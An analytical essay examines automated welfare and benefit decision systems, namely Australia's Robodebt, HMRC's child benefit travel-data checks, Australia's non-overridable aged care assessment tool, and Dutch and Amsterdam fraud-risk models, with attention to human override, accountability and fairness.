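Automation explains the speed of Robodebt better than it explains the error. From July 2015, before the online system existed, staff ran a manual version that relied on averaging far more than the department had previously. In early 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, introduced a manual step before any debt calculation that used averaging. This did little good because staff still had to apply the same rule, and the department continued to raise debts from averages until late 2019.

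*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) draws on the inquiry's report and counts 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 of them, and Carney puts the total it repaid or wrote off at $1.751 billion. Some recipients had been overpaid, but an average could not show which ones or how much they owed. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. By July 2017, Tudge knew of at least two deaths in which the family had identified the scheme as a factor.

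### The warnings and the end of the scheme

In late 2014, before the launch, Human Services described its idea to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. Lawyers there advised that debts based on averages might not be consistent with the law, which required calculations to use a person's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, received a written brief stating that the plan would need new legislation. He approved further work on it. By early March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that omitted averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. Cabinet adopted the measure as part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

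By December 2016, newspapers were running many stories about people with plainly wrong debts. Human Services paused the online system in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry. Officials gave him a false account of the 2014 legal advice. In April he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected law and policy, and ministers used his report to answer their critics.

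Some recipients went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews government decisions, and won. In a number of cases, its members ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. Human Services complied with those rulings but kept averaging other people's income. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that the department could have appealed if it thought the rulings wrong, but an appeal would have made them public. Elizabeth Bundy, the official who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted at the inquiry that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). In August 2018 a private law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it.

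The government changed course only after two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also took advice from the Solicitor-General, who concluded in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person's income had been steady. The second case, Amato, ended in November with a settlement and a court declaration that averaged income data were not enough to show a debt existed. On 19 November, shortly before the settlement became formal, the government announced it would no longer raise debts from these data alone.

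Recipients started a class action that same day. The government announced refunds in 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised that it was bound to lose part of the case. It settled that November, on the day the trial was due to begin. According to Carney's figures, a further settlement in 2025 cost $548.5 million and brought the total to $2.4 billion.

Holmes delivered her report in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that agencies explain such systems in plain language and make their rules available to independent experts, and that a public body audit the systems. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, but they are hard to reconcile with a later aged care assessment tool that assessors may not overrule. Carney thinks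 the reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual mistakes but do much less to prevent system-wide harm.

In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates corruption in the federal public sector. In March 2026, the commission published *Operation Myrtleford*, which found on the balance of probabilities that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the submission to Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either person to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made could not be used in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

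The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct: Morrison, the former Human Services secretary Kathryn Campbell, and the officials Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino. It did not review the scheme as a whole, and its finding did not rule out serious failures that fell short of corruption. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why a plan that needed new legislation in February no longer needed it in March.

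### Whose power was it?

The department used Robodebt's output to take money from people's current benefits, and it could seize the tax refunds of people who no longer received benefits. Most of the people affected would never have been among the 20,000 whose files staff used to review each year. During the online phase, the department issued debts without review, so staff had no real chance to override them. Recipients could contest a debt, but the notice did not explain the calculation, and a successful appeal removed only that person's debt.

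The claim that the software itself held this power is much harder to defend, because the software fails Lazar's test. The Royal Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described the automation as a set of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". Officials also kept effective control of it. They paused it in January 2017, changed it the following month and ended it in 2019.

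These leaders could also see what was happening, or could have found out if they had wanted to. Human Services had the information that Wiener's patient with ataxia lacked: its own 2014 analysis, the pilot and the tribunal rulings. After the pilot, staff drafted a brief for Campbell, but Withnell told them it would not go to her. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with managers in 2016 and wrote to Campbell in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

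If anything constrained the officials, it was the savings they had promised. The inquiry found that the pressure to deliver those savings meant stopping was never an option. The software made the promise look achievable, because a department that had to telephone employers could not have pursued 20,000 people a week. The officials still held the power, and Robodebt let them use it on far more people than they could have by hand.

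A smarter system would probably not have protected the people affected. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher at RMIT University, compared the scheme in the university's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* to giving a task to an underqualified employee. She rightly blamed human judgement, but her comparison suggests that a better-qualified machine could have done the job. The software divided by 26 correctly. A learned model might have guessed more accurately, perhaps by noticing that students often work during the summer, but a good guess about students in general is not evidence of what one student earned in one fortnight. Payslips would have been evidence, but the department had stopped asking employers for pay details.

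Lawyers at Social Services warned in 2014 that the plan was unlawful, and officials responded by removing averaging from the proposal's wording but keeping it in the plan. A system with general intelligence might have read the Social Security Act and pointed out the same problem. But Domingos's remedy assumes that people will use a more capable adviser well, and these officials disregarded advisers who were already capable enough.

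### British child benefit and the missing return flights

In 2025 the British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), also stopped payments because of a data match and left people to prove the match wrong. Child benefit is generally for families living in the United Kingdom, and HMRC had no reliable way to tell who had moved abroad. It therefore had the Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders, check claimants against airline data to find people who seemed to have left and not returned.

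HMRC knew that these data could not prove where someone lived, because they record an intention to travel and a traveller may cancel. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll tax records for signs that a claimant was still working in Britain. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that this check removed 12 per cent of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. When HMRC expanded the programme in August 2025, it had to use temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. By October it had opened 23,794 enquiries. It suspended payments at the start of each enquiry and asked the claimant for evidence of residence. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

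Families in Northern Ireland were especially likely to lose their payments. Someone who flew out of Belfast, returned through Dublin and crossed the land border appeared to have emigrated. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* describes a mother who never checked in for her flight because she was in hospital with sepsis, but whose record showed her taking it.

Published counts of wrongly suspended claimants differ. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* refers to more than 8,000 eligible claimants, but also reports that HMRC had confirmed 59 per cent of the 23,794 claims as eligible by April 2026, which would be about 14,000. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* puts the number at around 13,700 families. The match was still far better evidence than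 Robodebt's averages. HMRC confirmed that 38 per cent of the claimants it investigated were ineligible, and it estimated gross savings of £60 million.

HMRC also corrected itself much faster than Human Services, which had kept averaging for almost three years after the first public outcry. HMRC's problems became clear by mid-October 2025, and at the end of that month it stopped opening new enquiries. It brought back a simpler payroll check, restored some payments automatically and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. Its weakness was in how it decided to move the check. It had not put any one senior person in charge of the programme, and operational staff made the change without a formal risk assessment.

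HMRC already held the payroll records that would have cleared many of these families, so it hardly needed more intelligent software. When it restarted the programme in March 2026, it put a payroll check back at the beginning, excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland, and gave everyone a month to prove eligibility before it suspended any payment. It also limited new cases to 50 a week at first.

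## Australia's aged care assessment tool, which assessors may not overrule

Support at Home is an Australian federal programme that pays for help such as cleaning, meals and gardening so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. An assessor still interviews each applicant, whereas under Robodebt, Human Services took its staff out of the calculation. But since November 2025, the assessor has had to accept the level of ongoing home support that software called the Integrated Assessment Tool produces.

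### From an interview to a budget

The assessor asks about the person's mobility, cognition, daily life and wider circumstances, and enters the answers in a digital form. The form includes 11 established clinical instruments, and the assessor uses those the case requires. According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, the tool converts the answers into scores, then applies rules to place the person at one of eight funding levels. It can also direct people to a separate home support programme or classify them as ineligible.

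Internal emails and briefing papers, which the health department released under freedom of information law, give more detail. In these papers, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), officials describe an algorithm with three layers:

1. It identifies what the person is able to do.
2. It considers how well the person's existing help meets their needs.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with the same abilities and the same help.

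The Aged Care Rules 2025, which have the force of law, set out the first two layers. The third consists of regression equations that are not in the Rules and are much like the invented lender's formula described earlier.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the whole tool a "rules-based algorithm". According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*, the department said it was not aware of anyone using AI in the assessments. "Rules-based" fairly describes the first two layers. But the third layer is a regression equation, and the weights in such equations normally come from data, so it is probably a small learned model.

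The tool's developers tried to match the estimates of experts, who read assessment answers and judged how much support each person would need. A formula that reproduces such estimates may be more consistent than any single expert, but matching the experts does not show that their estimates were right. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, the best method would be to assess many people, record the care they received and check whether it led to good results. The article found no public evidence that anyone had done this.

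*What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, by the care company Mable, lists the yearly budgets that applied from November 2025, in Australian dollars. The last column shows how much a person loses if the tool puts them one level too low.

| Level | Budget per year | Difference from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,731 | – |
| 2 | $16,034 | $5,303 |
| 3 | $21,966 | $5,932 |
| 4 | $29,696 | $7,730 |
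| 5 | $39,697 | $10,001 |
| 6 | $48,114 | $8,417 |
| 7 | $58,148 | $10,034 |
| 8 | $78,106 | $19,958 |

Suppose an assessor believes a widower needs level 4, but the tool assigns him level 3. He loses $7,730 a year, or about $149 a week. If a care worker costs $100 an hour (an invented price), that would pay for about an hour and a half of help each week. At the top of the scale, being placed one level too low costs a person almost $20,000 a year.

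A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait for the money. At the end of June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. More than 6,400 had died while waiting for funding, according to data from earlier in the year. The figures don't show how many of them would have lived longer with help, or how many had the wrong priority.

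### How assessors lost the final say

The department began a three-month trial in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It then hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. The department had not yet decided to what extent a human would keep final responsibility for a person's funding.

Taylor Fry's opinion depended on this point. The reviewers mainly considered a system that would operate alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 rather than set funding directly. They called the possibility of "a human decision-maker still making the final funding decision" an important consideration. They did not examine the model itself, and they said that whether it would work well enough to replace a human was outside their scope. They also urged the department not to rely on their opinion alone.

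The reviewers found that assessors had used each of the two incontinence scales and the depression scale with fewer than 3 per cent of participants, or at most about 660 people. The reviewers thought this was probably because most participants did not meet the criteria for these scales. The low usage left relatively few cases from which to learn how incontinence and depression affect a person's needs.

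In October 2025, shortly before the launch, officials settled the new limits on overrides. Assessors could still depart from the tool's result to recommend a place in residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life care. But a message about the new assessment manual told them not to use the override function to change someone's level of ongoing home support, such as from level 3 to level 4. Talking points for calls to assessment organisations also said that the assessor must accept the result.

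Officials prepared answers to the objections they expected. One question began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and asked how anyone could know that the algorithm would be correct. The suggested reply cited the 22,000 assessments and said that assessors would still use clinical judgement when they completed the form. Another question asked whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. The answer was no, although assessors could choose culturally appropriate instruments.

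The software still had an override button, so assessors could change a home support level, but the department forbade them to. An assessor who pressed the button would have to enter a reason. The department planned to monitor the button's use and raise any departures from the guidance with the organisations that employed the assessors, and it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first.

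Officials believed the law required this. The Aged Care Act requires decisions about levels to follow the criteria in the Rules, and the department read section 81-10 of the Rules as allowing no ongoing level except the one the tool produces. But the government had written the Rules, so they do not fully explain why assessors could not overrule the tool.

### The case for a binding result

The department's main argument was that people with similar needs should receive similar funding, whoever assesses them. It also pointed out that money for aged care is limited. An assessor who sees one frail person has good reason to be generous, but does not see the people further down the queue who may wait longer as a result. A formula is also often more accurate than experts who decide case by case, as the research on parole and medical judgement showed.

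The tool's results are consistent only if assessors enter consistent information. Weisenberger (2026), in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*, reports that one in four people are assessed by telephone and never meet their assessor. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, the department also failed to check that all assessors had the clinical qualifications their jobs required. If one assessor notices that a man has trouble getting out of his chair and another, on the telephone, does not, the tool will give him two different levels.

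A fixed budget requires some way of rationing care, but a shortage of money cannot fully explain low awards if the government left money unspent. Rebekha Sharkie, a member of parliament from the small Centre Alliance party, said that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the previous financial year. Aged care minister Sam Rae blamed the underspend on a lack of capacity among care providers, while the industry body Ageing Australia said that providers could have helped another 30,000 people.

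Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, compared it to Robodebt, according to Aged Care Guide. In *Senate Speech*, Senator Scarr raised the case of a person with motor neurone disease who had sought more support. By July, Ageing Australia had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*.

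These complaints show that the tool produces some results that experienced people consider badly wrong, but they can't show how often, since people who receive a fair level rarely write to a senator. In official reviews, according to figures in Aged Care Guide, reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, so they changed 59 per cent of those they ruled on. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. The 59 per cent can't be taken as the failure rate for all assessments, because it covers only people who chose to challenge their results, and the department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 alone.

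### The Ombudsman's report and the Senate

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that the law did not allow assessors to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate. As Orange City Life reports, he wrote that "a reasonable person would, in my view, lack confidence" in the system's fairness and consistency. He also thought the department might still not "understand key components of the legal framework it created".

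Anderson's findings concern the law, the explanations and the checks. He did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were right, or establish how many people had received a wrong one, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). His findings are strong grounds for a clinical review, but they don't show that the tool is less accurate than assessors would be.

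He also examined the department's claim to have tested the system. In its response, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 later ones, which it had used to revise the algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials had already admitted they did not consult anyone on the final algorithm. The department had tried out the questions on a large scale, but not with the final algorithm setting a level that nobody at the interview can change.

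Anderson also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, on explaining automated decisions and on having a body to audit them. In a released email dated 19 October 2025, an official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", but noted that the Rules left out the regression equations. The department published information about the algorithm almost a year later, on 6 October 2026. Anderson said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box", and that it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use the published information to reproduce a result.

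One of his ten recommendations was to change the law so that decision-makers could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

The Senate had already passed a bill on 2 July to restore assessors' power to change a result if they believed the tool had understated someone's needs or priority. The Greens, the conservative Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored it together. The bill would also have required notices to explain how the tool was used and given people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment, according to HelloCare (2026). Labor, the governing party, opposed it, but that day Rae promised some human oversight of contested results, according to Egan's (2026) *Backtracking Minister promises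 to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. The following month the Senate voted against automated assessments altogether, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation*. Assessors still could not override the tool when Anderson reported.

A Senate committee then made 19 recommendations in an interim report in November, including an immediate law change to allow human intervention during assessment. It extended its inquiry until November 2027. The government plans to allow reviews in exceptional circumstances from January 2027, and an independent review of the tool should report in the first half of that year.

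An override at the interview would correct a person's level before they joined the queue. Under the government's plan, someone must refer the result to the department after the tool has got it wrong. Anderson doubted that this would be enough.

### Who could change a result

The tool has a large effect on people's lives, since it determines how much help they can buy and when. It is less clear how their lives would differ if human assessors made the decision. The department could begin to find out from the 2023 trial, which also recorded the services that assessors recommended, but at the time of Taylor Fry's review the department had not finished converting these into dollar amounts. In a better test, assessors would write down the level they would choose before seeing the tool's result.

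Assessors have almost no formal power to override a home support level, but they can still influence it because they fill in the form. An assessor who thinks the tool undervalues dementia could describe a borderline symptom as more serious than it is. There is no evidence of how often this happens. Exaggerating symptoms would be a poor substitute for an open override, which leaves a written reason that the department can examine.

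Applicants can ask the department to reconsider within 28 days of receiving the decision, but they often do not know which answers led to their level, so they struggle to identify what to dispute. Reviewers can presumably correct wrong answers, but if the answers are right and the formula handles them badly, the same Rules prevent reviewers from changing the level. Delay is especially harmful to people with progressive illnesses. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile : en Australie, un algorithme fixe les droits des seniors* (2026) reports that one family told the Ombudsman their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and extensive needs, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months.

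The government's leaders are in a much stronger position. They can revise the algorithm, amend the Rules or ask parliament to change the Act. The Rules had reached their tenth compilation by 1 August 2026 (Federal Register of Legislation, *Aged Care Rules 2025*, 2025), so amending them is not unusual. But these leaders lacked good information about the results. The department made too little use of complaints to find faults, and nobody had audited the algorithm. The leaders could have arranged for better use of complaints and an audit, so on the test of effective control they are more like the executive who never asks for the error figures than the one whose supplier refuses to provide them.

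More capable software might help with part of this. A model trained on what happened to people after they received care could be more accurate than one that copies experts' estimates, and it might recognise that someone with motor neurone disease will soon need much more help. But it would still make some mistakes, and under the present Rules an assessor who spotted one could do nothing about it. Assessors can already see the problem in many of the cases that upset them.

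This case is the best fit so far for the second sense of institutional power, in which software limits an organisation's own staff. But the government, rather than the software, imposed the limit by writing it into law. The department enforced it by instruction, and the button that would have let assessors disagree stayed on their screens.

### Job-seekers and disability budgets

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework suspends or cancels job-seekers' income support when they do not meet requirements such as attending appointments. The law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but nobody had coded that discretion into the system, and it cancelled payments anyway. This comes closer to a program taking a decision away from the institution than the aged care case does, where the software includes an override that the law, as officials read it, does not allow.

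The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organisations, complained to the Ombudsman in December 2024 about potentially illegal cancellations. In a press release on Medianet (2024), it demanded that the government publish the legal advice that had cast doubt on the system. The Ombudsman reported in August 2025. According to ACOSS (2025), the framework suspends the payments of nearly 240,000 people every three months. That figure shows the system's reach, but not how many people unlawfully lost their payments.

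The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled Australians, is moving towards computer-guided tools that would generate a person's budget after a needs assessment. Critics call this "robo-planning". A 2026 bill also deals with automated "evaluative determinations", which are decisions that require judgement as well as calculation. The World Socialist Web Site, which strongly opposes the bill, reports in *Australia* (2026) that a Senate inquiry received thousands of submissions and heard widespread opposition. It expects the government to push the bill through anyway. The effect on disabled people will depend largely on whether an official who has met them may replace the computed budget.

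## Dutch fraud-risk models: one that ran for years and one that was stopped

Robodebt's software calculated debts, and Australia's aged care tool sets budgets. Many benefit offices give software the more limited job of choosing which claims staff should examine. An official then reads the file and decides, so the software doesn't take anything away from anyone by itself. But an investigation can delay a payment that a family depends on and reveal small mistakes that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The consequences of being chosen depend on what officials do to the people they investigate.

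The Dutch tax authority used a fraud-risk model for childcare benefit from 2013 to 2019, during a scandal that ruined many families and brought down the government. The city of Amsterdam tried to build a fair one for welfare applications, tested it on real applicants in 2023 and dropped it that year.

### How the childcare model chose its cases

The Dutch government reimburses part of what working or studying parents pay for childcare, from a third for the richest families to 96 per cent for the poorest. Toeslagen, the benefits division of the tax authority, pays in advance and calculates the exact amount after the year has ended, so a mistake in an application can grow into a debt. It introduced its "risk classification model" in 2013 to find mistakes before it paid. The most detailed account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July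 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The authority's investigators questioned staff and obtained eight of the model's scorecards.

1. Staff gave a learning algorithm examples of correct and incorrect applications from the past.
2. The algorithm produced a scorecard, which assigned points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre.
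3. Every month, the software scored all new applications and changes. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the closer its risk score came to 1.
4. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to staff, who checked them by hand. The software turned most of the others into formal decisions automatically.

Toeslagen also described the last step differently, saying that staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8. The finance ministry later reported in its review, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, that between 2014 and 2019 staff manually handled about 79,000 people the model had selected. A hundred a month would come to only 7,200 over those six years, but the review also covered housing benefit.

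The model learned to recognise incorrect applications, which are a poor proxy for fraud because they include those from parents who misread the form as well as those from criminals who invented a child. The tax authority maintained that it was only looking for inaccuracies, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) treats the model as a form of fraud monitoring because the authority's policy documents from 2016 described such checks as a way to catch both errors and abuse early.

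One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two possible answers were nine points apart. The director of Toeslagen told the investigators that not being Dutch raised an applicant's risk but was never enough on its own to produce a high score. The software did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted people with dual nationality as Dutch. Citizenship disappeared from the scorecard in October 2018 only because it no longer helped to predict errors when staff retrained the model. In 2022, the ministry's review found that another indicator, called "age-BSN" after the Dutch citizen service number, had also had a discriminatory effect. The model disproportionately selected single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality.

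Officials who received a flagged file could not see which indicators had produced the score. This makes automation bias more likely, because an official who finds nothing wrong cannot tell whether the model was mistaken or the search was too quick.

### From a flag to a debt

A flag had limited immediate consequences. Officials could postpone the decision, which delayed the payment, and they usually asked the parent for documents. If they then accepted the application, Toeslagen paid what it owed, including any arrears.

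The financial ruin came from the rules officials applied to any mistake they found. Amnesty International reports that Toeslagen could demand back everything it had paid over a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution. The sums easily reached tens of thousands of euros, and poorer parents often owed more because they had received more. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

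In a hypothetical example, two families each receive €12,000 in a year and forget to sign the same page. The model flags one family, and an official then notices its missing signature. That family must repay the €12,000, while the other keeps its money. The model's flag determines which family repays, although the model does not decide that anyone should.

If an official had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, Toeslagen assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let the parent pay in instalments. Parents who asked which document was missing often received no answer. Toeslagen had a financial reason to be severe, because its fraud detection had to recover enough money to cover its own costs.

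Officials also singled people out by nationality without using the model. From 2013, a team that looked for organised fraud, often through childcare agencies, routinely requested the nationalities of the parents involved. In January 2014, the team followed up a report that someone had filed tax returns with false deductions for 120 to 150 people from a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. Officials retrieved the records of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for a benefit, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. Their analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The tax authority told the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it had not investigated these people further, but the regulator could not confirm this. A month later, officials did the same with 363 Bulgarian applicants and summoned 246 of them.

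The team did not use the model to choose these cases, according to the tax authority, but it sometimes looked up the risk scores of people already under suspicion. De Vries (2022), answering parliamentary questions in *Vragen van het lid Azarkan (DENK) aan de staatssecretarissen van Financiën*, referred to a letter that April about the wider use of the score.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives an algorithm "a leading role" in the scandal. Amnesty's description of the model as a small but important part of it fits the evidence better. Toeslagen would have ruined any family it caught with a missing signature, however it found them, and it found many without the model. The model added to the harm by making some kinds of people, including foreigners, more likely to come under rules that punished small mistakes heavily.

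### The fines and the compensation

Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud. Some lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke up under the strain. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the injustice was unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. It admitted that people with foreign or dual nationality had been more likely to be investigated.

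The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the money. Payment was slow, partly because politicians kept changing their demands and the procedure was complicated, and was still unfinished in 2025.

The data protection authority found three violations. Toeslagen had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need, and it had used nationality both in the model and in its search for organised fraud. The authority ruled that both uses of nationality were discriminatory as well as unlawful. It did not object to every use of nationality, since a foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on legal residence. But the model did not check residence. An indicator that combined nationality with registration in a Dutch municipality or a valid residence permit would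 have been more accurate and less intrusive.

In November 2021, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed fines of €750,000 for the stored second nationalities and €1 million for each of the other two violations. It estimated that the violations had affected hundreds of thousands of people to some degree, and possibly more than a million. The fines were high partly because the tax authority had misled the regulator. In July 2017, the tax authority's director-general stated that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Toeslagen did not correct these statements until April 2019.

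A fine is a weak way to control a government department. A lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing* pointed out that the €2.75 million came from taxpayers and went back into the budget that funds the tax authority.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated it jointly. Their account is in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the calculations are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

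When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that it would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

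The developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a learned model that calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up, so anyone looking at a score can see what raised it. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies for ethnicity such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged anyone with a score above 0.56.

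Leaving out nationality did not make the results equal. The city ran the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the people it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
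| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to foreigners by the first three measures and to Dutch citizens by the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure because it regarded needless investigations as the main harm and wanted every group to bear an equal share. Applicants with a non-Western nationality fared nearly twice as badly on that measure as those with a Western one.

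To correct this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. They did the reverse for people whose applications had not deserved it. This made the algorithm less likely to associate the characteristics of non-Western applicants with errors. Afterwards, the share of wrongly flagged people was almost the same in both groups. In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

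The improvement made the model less fair in other ways, and the figures in the table help to show why. If the city had cut wrongful flags from 17.7 to 13.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants, to match the Dutch rate, and kept all the correct flags (35.4 per cent), it would have flagged 49.1 per cent of non-Dutch applicants, and only 28 per cent of those flags would have been wrong. For Dutch applicants, the share of flags that were wrong would still have been 40 per cent, so the gap between the groups on this measure would have almost doubled, from about 6 percentage points to 12. When the share of applications that deserve investigation differs between groups, a model generally cannot be fair on all these measures at once. The real reweighting also made things worse for full-time parents, whom the model was already more likely to flag wrongly.

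### The objections and the pilot

The city consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed it. After city staff presented the plan in autumn 2021, the council persuaded them to use fewer inputs and exclude age, but it still wanted the project to end. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that using an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. When fraud is that rare, even a fairly accurate model can raise mostly false alarms.

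Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular district, and that such biases would be hard to detect. This is a serious problem because each smaller group contains fewer cases to test. But it also applies to caseworkers, whose reasons are harder to inspect than a formula with 15 inputs.

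The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in mid-2023. People it flagged could now be investigated, but staff still made the decisions. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

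The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreigners. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The pilot was small, so chance may account for some of these differences. The model also failed in its main purpose, as it led to more investigations rather than fewer, and the share that proved justified was hardly different from that of caseworkers.

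Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that suited the training cases but was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, because they came from people whom caseworkers already suspected. Under the manual process, caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants. The city could have raised the threshold, but that might not have removed the reversed bias, which is harder to explain.

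The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Why one city could stop

In both cases, a flag exposed the applicant to questions and delay, but the consequences of a small mistake differed. Amsterdam's investigators could recommend a correction to the paperwork or a lower payment, as well as a rejection. However, the city did not have complete freedom. Its spokesperson complained that national law obliges municipalities to punish people.

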